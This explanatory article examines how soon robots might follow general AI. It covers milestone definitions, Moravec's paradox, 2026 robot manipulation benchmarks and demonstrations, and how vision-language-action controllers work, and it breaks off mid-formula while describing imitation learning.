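# Will robots follow general AI within one to two years?

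## What does it mean to say that robots will follow general AI within a year or two?

General AI, also called AGI (artificial general intelligence) or "powerful AI", is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the cognitive work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Some AI company leaders and researchers expect it within a few years, and some of them also expect robots to do most physical work perhaps one or two years later. The lag is the time between the arrival of general AI and some stated milestone in the automation of physical work. It is separate from the arrival date, so a person who expects general AI next year can still think that robots won't replace plumbers for decades.

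The figure of one or two years became well known through a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether robotics would be "quickly solved" once there is a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for very capable AI. Patel reasoned that people can learn to teleoperate today's robots (control them from a distance), while AI models cannot yet do this productively. If future models learn as people do, he argued, that problem should go away at once.

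Amodei agreed about robotics but did not think it depended on human-like learning. A model might learn to control an unfamiliar robot on the job. It could also train on many video games, simulated robots and computer screens and then generalize, or learn from its context, the working memory of a single session. However models acquire the skill, Amodei expects them to be better than people at both designing and controlling robots. He also said the robotics industry would earn trillions of dollars, with the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast diffusion" as other AI, and added, "maybe tack on another year or two."

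Amodei mentioned the extra year or two only after the talk had moved to revenue and diffusion, the spread of a working technology through the economy. He had already discussed design and control without putting a number on either. The most natural reading is that capable models solve the technical problem more or less as they arrive, and the industry then takes a year or two to grow. On a looser reading, the delay could also cover design and control, because the question just before the figure is whether robotics will "be revolutionized", the word Amodei had used for both. On either reading, the figure is a spoken guess with a "maybe" in front of it, and Amodei did not specify how many robots there would be or what share of the work they would do.

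The word "same" also needs examining. Amodei knows at first hand how AI software spreads. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Even so, large companies adopted its coding tool many months later than start-ups did, because of legal review and the work of setting it up for everyone. Those delays affected a product that a developer can simply start using. Robots would face them too, and each robot has to be built first.

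### What counts as general AI

A month before the interview, Amodei described the "country of geniuses" in *The Adolescence of Technology* as millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The model has every interface available to a person working virtually and runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and could in theory design robots for its own use. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

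*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) sets a lower bar for AGI, an AI that can take on a task as a skilled employee would and costs no more than one. It also remarks that definitions of AGI focus on cognitive work. The lag between AGI and robots should be shorter if AGI means the equivalent of a million tireless laureates than if it means a competent remote employee, because the more demanding definition is met later.

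Either way, the definition leaves out a great deal of work. The research group Epoch AI defined remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and had a language model sort the job tasks in O*NET, a large database of US occupations. The model classified about 34% of the tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had five remote tasks among their five most important. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, based on survey answers about working conditions, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of wages.

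An AI could therefore meet the definition and leave about two thirds of job tasks unchanged. The share left for robots is smaller than that, because plenty of in-person work doesn't require dexterity. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives teachers and pharmacists as examples, and contrasts them with car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose jobs do require it.

It is less clear whether the definition already includes controlling robots. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that did literally all remote work would do that too, and the lag to skilled robot control would be zero by definition. Amodei's wording supports this strict reading, because it includes superhuman skill at any "remote operations" the interface allows, and Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could in fact run a robot. But few people earn their living by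 teleoperation. An AI could replace accountants, lawyers and programmers, and convince nearly everyone that general AI had arrived, while still controlling a robot arm badly, because a computer connection gives it access to the arm but not the skill to use it.

A definition of AGI can also assume that robots will follow soon. The one offered by the blog Second Thoughts depends on highly capable robots following knowledge-work AI "within a few years at most". When a reader asked how plausible this was, the author cited recent progress in robot software, the help AI would give to robotics research, and the investment that would arrive once success looked close, but called the whole argument "handwaving".

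### The parts of a robot

A robot runs in a loop. Sensors, such as cameras, rangefinders and touch sensors, measure the surroundings and the positions of the robot's joints. The controller, a program, turns those measurements into the next movement, and actuators carry it out. Actuators are mostly electric motors, which often drive a joint through reducing gears that trade speed for turning force. At the end of the arm is a gripper, which can be anything from two flat fingers to a jointed hand. Hans Moravec listed much the same parts in *The Universal Robot* (1991) and worried about weight, because standard motors were heavy and needed equally heavy gears. In arguments about the lag, people tend to call the controller the brain and everything else the body.

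Most factory robots have very little brain in this sense. A welding arm on a car line joins the same two pieces of metal thousands of times, and would repeat the same motions if the car were missing. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) calls a robot autonomous only if it can perceive its environment, make decisions and act without human control, which rules out the large majority of industrial robots now installed.

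Autonomous robots do two kinds of task, navigation (getting from one place to another) and manipulation (moving, gripping, fitting or using objects). In early 2026 Rivière and Denain found navigation in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, carrying goods around warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remained largely in the laboratory.

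Part of the reason is that a delivery robot succeeds mainly by not touching things, while a robot that manipulates objects has to deal with how they move or change shape when touched. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, which behave so differently when picked up that they are hard to capture in one general model. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the newsletter that manipulation is the core unsolved problem and that solving it would unlock "90% plus of the value" in robotics. The percentage is one executive's rough guess, but his point is still a good reason to discount videos of robots that run or do backflips, since balance and speed are poor evidence that a machine could fit a pipe under a sink.

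### Four places to stop the clock

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take to arrive. The date when robots "follow" depends just as much on the definition. People who say "robots will follow" may mean any of four milestones.

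*Skilled control* is the point at which an AI controls existing robots as well as a skilled human operator does. This is a software milestone, so once one copy of the AI has the skill, every copy can have it.

*Capable bodies* means that robot bodies exist which could do most manual jobs if they were controlled well enough. Engineers can test this without AI by having a skilled person operate the robot remotely and seeing which jobs get done. Capable bodies may therefore exist before AI can control them. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, thought that engineers could already build bodies adequate for manual work and lacked only the minds to control them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra leaned towards brains as the bigger obstacle, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee replied that current humanoids come nowhere near a human's ability to handle objects.

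*Mass production* means that factories build millions of such robots each year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, separate this from capability by assuming that robots can already perform most manual tasks and asking how quickly industry could make them.

*Most physical work* needs a careful definition. Measured by output, machines already do most of the work on a modern farm. Planned Obsolescence estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without them. Without people, however, yields would fall by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle. A usable version of the milestone counts hours instead, and is reached when robots do more than half of the hours of physical work that people were doing when general AI arrived.

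Suppose, purely for illustration, that general AI arrives in January 2030 and that events then run as follows. All the dates are invented.

| Milestone | Date reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled control | January 2031 | 1 year |
| Capable bodies | January 2033 | 3 years |
| Mass production | January 2036 | 6 years |
| Most physical work | January 2040 | 10 years |

People could agree about every event after general AI arrives and still disagree about how soon robots followed, because they mean different things by the claim. An AI researcher could report that it took less than a year, while a trade union that represents cleaners could report that it took ten.

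Some disagreements about the lag are of this kind, but others are real. The largest are about how long it would take to go from a capable prototype to a large fleet. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion robots, whereas Binder describes production rising from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Amodei's own measure, trillions of dollars in revenue, does not match any of the four, but arithmetic shows roughly where it falls among them. Binder's example robot costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. If makers sell such robots outright, each trillion dollars of yearly revenue requires about 33 million sales. If they rent them out at the full human wage, each robot brings in about $263,000 a year, and a trillion dollars requires a fleet of just under 4 million. Competition would lower that rate, so the fleet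 would have to be larger. An industry with trillions in revenue has therefore most likely reached mass production. If Amodei meant that robots would earn that much within the extra year or two, his forecast is far bolder than one about skilled control, and it leaves very little time to build up production.

### Moravec's paradox

The traditional reason to expect robots to lag behind general AI is now known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

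Moravec watched reasoning programs advance faster than robots. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and Moravec describes the results as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

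Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organized for both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice the imbalance because seeing and moving look easy when everyone can do them. Until recently, they also had no other thinker whose reasoning could reveal the weakness of their own.

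Moravec attributed the lag mostly to a shortage of computing power and did not conclude that robots would always be behind. From a comparison with the circuitry of the retina, Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, a million times what a personal computer managed in 1999, and that two or three more decades of progress would close the gap. The hardware has arrived roughly on that schedule. Erdil puts the brain at the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, similar to a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. Robots have not kept up, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain the lag. In 1991 Moravec expected the first universal robots between about 2000 and 2010 and thought some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain knew of no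 robot that had attempted a complete recipe.

Erdil looks for the rest of the explanation in the brain's algorithms, and revises the evolutionary argument accordingly. The skills that are hard to reproduce are old and were also valuable enough for natural selection to keep improving them, as perception and movement were. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Abundant training data can also make up for worse algorithms. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before plumbing or surgery.

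AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* questions whether the paradox exists, objecting that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly hard for one side and easy for the other. They ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Omitting those two groups produces an inverse relation whether or not one holds in general.

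This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to the narrower historical record, in which programs that reason have been ahead of machines that handle objects for half a century. But it does undermine any attempt to derive a number of years from that record. Computer vision was once a standard example of a skill that evolution had perfected and machines could not match. Then, around 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved sharply thanks to deep learning, whose main ideas researchers had largely worked out before *Mind Children* came out. Manipulation could stay hard for another decade or improve just as abruptly, and its evolutionary age does not help predict which. The paradox also does not address how long factories would need to build the robots, since it concerns only the skill of controlling them.

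## How far behind are robots today?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* certified the proof using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI is further from mastering ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. General AI has therefore not arrived, but agents improved greatly in those thirteen months.

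Robots are harder to score because every trial needs a machine, a room and someone to put the objects back. Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey is a good starting point because it compares robots on concrete tasks.

### Fourteen tasks on a five-step scale

The survey covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each, Rivière and Denain looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means success on objects, places, tasks or robots that were not in the training data. They judged whichever robot did the task best, whatever its shape.

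They then placed each task on a five-step scale. The lowest step, *early research stage*, means robots have shown only fragments of the task. *Significant limits in lab* means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is *validated in lab* once robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings, so that a company could consider using them. *Pilot deployment* is real use within a limited area or scope, and *production deployment* is commercial use with proven economic value.

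| Rating, February 2026 | Industry | Homes | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking warehouse items | – | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | – | – | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting parcels | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | – |
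| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot. Of the 11 tasks that consist mainly of handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

Amazon's Vulcan, the main example of a warehouse picking robot, is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It works at close to human speed and adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan works in an area without people, has a very limited range of movement, and occasionally needs human help with an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, appears to unload heavy boxes faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it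 to the right place first.

In a demonstration, a humanoid robot took about four times as long to sort parcels as an average worker. Figure, the Californian start-up that makes the robot, filmed it working at a conveyor belt for an hour without a cut. The robot turned packages to expose their barcodes, spread out the plastic ones so that a scanner could read them, and handled cardboard more roughly. Figure claimed 95% accuracy but did not show the robot coping with other types of parcel.

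How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the item. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that trains robot controllers, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. It took about five times as long as a person on simple items, at least ten times as long on jeans, and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt. DYNA Robotics had the best evidence of sustained work. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate. However, towels are uniform, and no company had yet deployed a robot that could fold the full range of basic clothes.

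The cable task requires a robot to connect a data cable, a power cable and an external cable such as HDMI in a desktop computer, and the computer must then start normally. No robot has tried the whole job. In one experiment with easier access, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. A PC case is harder because the robot can barely see or reach the ports and has to route the cables through narrow gaps.

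The furniture task requires a robot to assemble an unfamiliar IKEA piece in no more than four times the average person's time. In the closest attempt, a Berkeley robot held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The robot worked with only one type of plank, and the last plank had purpose-built handles.

Robots had been shown cooking more often than assembling furniture. Chefs use a robot called Zippy to cook meat at roughly 60% of human speed, once someone has peeled and cut the ingredients, and other robots have made an omelet or a peanut butter sandwich. Cooking's low rating is partly due to Rivière and Denain's demanding definition, which required a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten recordings of the task done correctly.

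### Precision, transfer and speed

A robot that only has to get somewhere can avoid touching objects, and it can also tolerate small errors. Being 10 centimeters off course doesn't matter when it crosses a room, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Navigation skills learned in simulation also transfer to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do. Mining companies already run thousands of autonomous trucks with little human oversight. But delivery robots were confined to small zones, where the wheeled ones occasionally got stuck in the road, and the best four-legged robots ran for only two hours on a battery.

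Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck for manipulation. A warehouse owner can arrange the building around a robot that can do only one job, but a household can't, because people buy new pans, change the duvet and move the furniture. Lack of transfer also limits the value of some very skillful demonstrations. A robot that can only put one brand of earphones into one case competes with purpose-built machinery, which would do the job better.

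Companies working on the hardest tasks hope to solve this with robot foundation models, controllers trained on data from many tasks or robots and then adapted to a particular job. Some evidence supports this approach. In 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the Toyota Research Institute found that one such model did at least as well as controllers trained for single tasks on nearly every task. In February 2026, however, the best results on hard tasks still required extra training for each task.

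Robots in the survey were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household may not care how long the laundry takes if everyone is out. That is reasonable for homes, but in paid work the longer day makes up only part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that is three times slower does 6.7 hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two hours. One robot would therefore replace between 0.25 and 0.83 of a person working an eight-hour shift. To match that person, it could be at most 2.5 times slower.

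### How to read a robot demonstration

Much of the evidence on robot manipulation is video that companies chose to release. A video shows that a robot did something once, under conditions the viewer often has to guess.

One of those conditions is whether the robot was acting on its own. The home robot Neo, from the company 1X, has watered plants on camera, but apparently not autonomously. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A robot that needs such help can still be useful, but the company is still paying for human attention.

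Edited videos can hide failures. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average in a set of difficult tasks. At that rate, a film crew would need only about two takes to film a success. An uncut hour-long video like Figure's parcel video is much better evidence, because it includes the mistakes. Speeding up footage can also hide how slow robots are. Companies have shown robots tidying bedrooms at up to ten times their real speed. The start-up SkildAI varied the speed within its earphone video, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

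It also matters whether a demonstration involved resets, in which a person puts the objects back in their starting positions between attempts. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute dishwasher task with no resets and no human intervention, and a good demonstration should include a statement like this. DYNA went much further with a continuous 24-hour run, in which a robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no intervention. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, so if the robot worked at 60% of human speed, as the survey reports, a person would need a full minute per napkin.

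Whether the setting was new to the robot is the hardest thing to judge from video. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Even a claim that the setting was new can mean several things. A robot may work in an unfamiliar kitchen and still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or the food has dried onto the plates. Nobody had tested such variations when the survey came out.

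A convincing robot may also turn out not to be worth keeping. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, October 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms, on Amazon's news site. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a test that avoided many of these problems. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them without any new training. He released four hours of video and a write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 is the robot's controller, and "zero-shot" means it had no training examples from those homes.

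The robot had three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, gives the rules. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It had to fold each towel completely and put it in the basket. On the bed, the pillows and the corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, and the duvet had to lie flat. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention as a failure. It used one fixed version of the controller for each chore and a different starting arrangement for each trial. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the chores.

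Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the scoring was blind. Figure ran the same trials with a second model that had the same design, training settings and chore data, but had not first been trained on Index, the company's large dataset of human behavior. That model succeeded 9% of the time. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error on the 56% is about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more if trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together.

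The second model was a weak baseline, however. It started from random values and learned only from the chore data, so the comparison tests Index against no broad training at all. It does not establish that human behavior is a better starting point than, say, a model of images and text, which Figure used for the previous controller, Helix 02. Helix 02 needed data from the place where it was going to work. In Figure's comparison of the two controllers, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unseen homes as Helix 02 did at a single site, with half as much task-specific data. That is real progress in transferring skills to new places, but if Figure scored both in the same way, Helix 02 failed nearly half the time in a place it had trained for.

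极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), reported that others in the industry said the model did not really generalize at all. Some of that disagreement may be about what "generalize" means. As 腾讯科技 explains, Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores, using data from other places. The test used new homes and objects but familiar chores, so it doesn't show whether the robot could clean a bathroom. It is still strong evidence of transfer to new places, and 30 homes are a much better sample than one.

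The robot was slow at only some tasks. 智东西 reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that, in the videos, it tidied a living room in about a minute and a half and tried again from another angle when it missed its grip on the last item. Folding four towels took it more than five minutes.

Figure's 56% is higher than the 41.3% that Claude scored on freelance projects, but Claude was tested on professional jobs that someone had paid for, while Figure picked three short chores and trained for them. A household would also want several chores done in a row. If each has a 56% chance of success and the failures are independent, the robot will finish three in a row only 18% of the time. Rivière and Denain thought that a robot costing around $20,000 could find a large consumer market if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. They put the price of Figure's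 current humanoid at $130,000.

### Tests by outsiders

Figure designed and ran its own test. Outside testing is rarer in robotics than in language modeling, mainly because of the expense. An evaluator needs either a large simulation or real robots and someone to reset the test setup between trials, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains.

On RoboArena, a service run by the research community, volunteers run two controllers, judge which did better, and feed the result into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Under the standard formula, a controller rated *d* points above its rival should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this method because it needs fewer trials, and because tasks chosen by many different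 people make it harder to tune a controller to the test. However, Elo ratings are relative, so the best controller in the table may still fail at most of what a cleaner does in a morning.

People have already tried to exploit the system. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete their assigned comparisons. An evaluator can skew the ranking by choosing which comparisons to complete.

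Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts robots' failure rate on household tasks at 88%, the number in the title of Ticong's (2026) *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. In the same report, AI agents fail roughly one attempt in three. Figure's 44% failure rate is consistent with the 88% rate, because a company that chooses three chores and trains for them should do better than robots facing household tasks in general. The 88% rate is probably closer to what a buyer would have experienced in early 2026 with a robot that was supposed to do everything.

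In December 2026 Amazon unveiled FAR-1, the latest large model for robotics, which handles several kinds of data. It beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026). Better vision should help a robot, but these results don't settle how far behind robots are, because a model can recognize a cable perfectly and still be unable to plug it in. When Anthropic tested general models on robot arms, the models manipulated objects far better with the help of a trained robot controller than when they moved the arm directly.

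### The Humanoid Olympics

The most spectacular robot results of 2026 were athletic. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August, two humanoids ran 100 meters in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, and then crashed into a padded wall (Scientific American, *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*). More than 2,000 robots took part (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026). The robots did worse at practical tasks such as hammering nails (Nature, *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws*, 2026).

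The first games, in 2025, had already disappointed the roboticist Benjie Holson, who wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that people really want robots to do their chores. He admired the videos of robots folding laundry, but thought that folding happened to suit the available techniques and that a truly general robot would need new ones. So he set his own challenges. He later explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that existing robots relied on cameras, had no sense of touch, and used simple, imprecise grippers. He looked for tasks that would force engineers beyond those limits, such as unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter.

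Robots completed nearly all of the tasks within three months, about 15 months sooner than Holson had expected. They also did not need the new techniques. Holson visited Physical Intelligence, whose robots performed many of the tasks, and learned that the robots had no force sensors. An operator had remotely guided a robot through a task hundreds of times, and the company had trained a model on the recordings. Holson concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

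Physical Intelligence's success rate on these tasks averaged 52%, and for most of them the company had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening any other lock. Completing a challenge once is therefore much easier than doing the job for a living. But Holson is an expert who chose the tasks because they looked hard, and he expected them to remain unsolved about six times as long as they did. Anyone who says today that a manual skill is safely beyond robots could easily make the same mistake.

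Holson has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. None of the first tasks required a robot to react quickly, so one new task is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away.

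## How does a learned robot controller work, and where does it fail?

Most recent results in manipulation come from a kind of controller called a vision-language-action model, for which catching a thrown egg would be hard. The model is first trained on images and text, and then learns from recordings of robots to output movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the idea to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. In one test, Google sent RT-2 a camera image and asked what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photo stood on the counter. RT-2 returned a short string of numbers that gave the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches and sent a new image, and the cycle repeated until the can reached the photo. Taylor Swift did not appear in any of the robot recordings,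 but RT-2 could recognize her because of its earlier training on web data.

Physical Intelligence built its π0 family on the same principle. It introduced π0 in October 2024, π0.5 and π0.6 in 2025, and π0.7 in April 2026.

### One grasp, step by step

One example task in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) is peeling vegetables, which the robot has to start by picking up the peeler.

π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras: one in front of the robot, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. Each camera can also supply frames from the past few seconds, which give the model a short memory. The model also receives the position of every joint as a row of numbers. The text prompt contains the overall task, the current step and details of how to carry it out, such as the desired speed and quality. None of these inputs measures touch, so the model has to infer from the images and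 the gripper's position whether the robot is holding the peeler.

The largest part of π0.7, the backbone, processes the images and the text. It is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns. Gemma has already learned from other data what a peeler looks like, so it doesn't have to learn that from the robot recordings.

The backbone passes its results to the action expert, a network of 860 million parameters that outputs 50 movements at a time, each with a target position for every joint. Roboticists call such a sequence an action chunk. The action expert starts with 50 random movements and refines them in five passes until they form a smooth reach towards the peeler. On most of the company's robots, the full chunk would last one second.

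The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 movements before it switches to a newer chunk based on fresh images. If the peeler has rolled away, the newer chunk directs the robot to its new position. A three-second grasp uses 6 to 10 chunks.

For longer jobs, another model with the same design chooses the steps, and an image generator can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later. The picture can show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grasp the handle.

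According to *VLALagBench* (2026), several other recent models, including Nvidia's GR00T N1, combine a backbone with an action expert in this way. OpenVLA, an open-source model, instead outputs movements as a series of separate symbols, much as RT-2 did.

### Twenty milliseconds per command

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds (ms). A simple program compares each joint's target with its actual position and adjusts the motor accordingly. The large model is too slow to supply commands one by one, so it produces them in chunks. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that one chunk took 73 ms on a consumer graphics card: 14 ms to encode the images, 32 ms for the backbone, and 27 ms for ten passes through the action expert. Mobile robots that reached the graphics card over Wi-Fi waited another 13 ms. On an H100, π0.7 takes 38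 ms in its simplest form and up to 127 ms with memory and goal images.

If each run of π0 produced a single movement, the robot would receive only about 14 commands a second. Instead, each run produces a chunk of movements that lasts up to a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out that this lets a robot act more often than its model runs.

The simplest way to use chunks is to execute one, stop, and wait for the next. *vla.cpp* (2026) measured how much this slowed an industrial arm as it picked up a cup and dropped it in a basket. The arm executed each chunk of 25 movements at 20 per second, then waited. On the fastest of four computing set-ups, the next chunk arrived after 0.111 seconds and the arm averaged 17.7 movements per second. On the slowest, the chunk took 3.65 seconds and the average fell to 5.0. In 80 trials, every failure occurred as the arm released the cup.

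A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it executes the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk steers the arm over an obstacle and the new one steers it underneath, switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them sends it into the obstacle. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) describe a solution in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. Their program works out which movements the robot will complete before the new chunk is ready and treats those as fixed. The model then fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from those movements, much as an image editor fills a hole in a photo.

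Tests of this method used π0.5 on six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not slow the robot's progress, whereas robots that stopped and waited became steadily slower as the delay grew. With averaged chunks, the same delays made the arms shake so badly that they triggered a safety stop.

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) describes a trade-off in which committing to more movements leaves more time for computing but delays feedback. If a robot executes 25 movements per chunk and needs 0.1 seconds to compute the next chunk, it can take 0.6 seconds to respond to an event that occurs just after a camera image, which is probably longer than an egg tossed across three feet would stay in the air.

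### Slow and fast models

Other companies give the slow and fast parts of the job to different models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a backbone that runs in a data center and responds in under 160 ms, and a smaller decoder on the robot that produces the movements. Turning an image into a chunk of movements takes about 250 ms, but each chunk contains several movements, so the robot still receives 50 commands a second.

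Figure separated the two further in the first version of Helix, announced in February 2025. A model with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. Another, with 80 million parameters, combined the latest interpretation with its own camera input and issued commands 200 times a second. Roboticists often call the slow model System 2 and the fast one System 1, terms from psychology.

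In π0, by contrast, the backbone and the action expert work from the same image and produce each chunk together. Only the choice of steps and the goal images in π0.7 are updated less often. A separate fast model can respond to a slipping object before the slow model has finished processing the previous scene. According to Black, Galliker and Levine, however, the fast model has to stay small and needs its own training method. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, from August 2026, describes a system trained with random delays so that its fast part learns to use the newest image to correct outdated guidance from the cloud.

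A general AI could serve as the slow model in the two-speed design even if it took several seconds to answer, as long as the fast controller was skilled enough to handle the objects.

### Learning by imitation

These models learn mainly from demonstrations, most of which come from people operating robots remotely. Let *o* stand for what the robot sensed at some moment, *c* for the prompt, and *A* for the chunk of movements that the demonstrator made next. Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to

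maximize the average of log *p*(*A* | *o*, *c*; *θ*) over all recorded moments,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's movements. In other words, the model learns to predict what the person did. Nothing in the formula measures whether the task succeeded, so a model trained on clumsy demonstrations learns to be clumsy.

For a chunk of continuous movements, this probability is hard to compute. The π0 models therefore use an approximation, flow matching. During training, a program mixes the demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε*:

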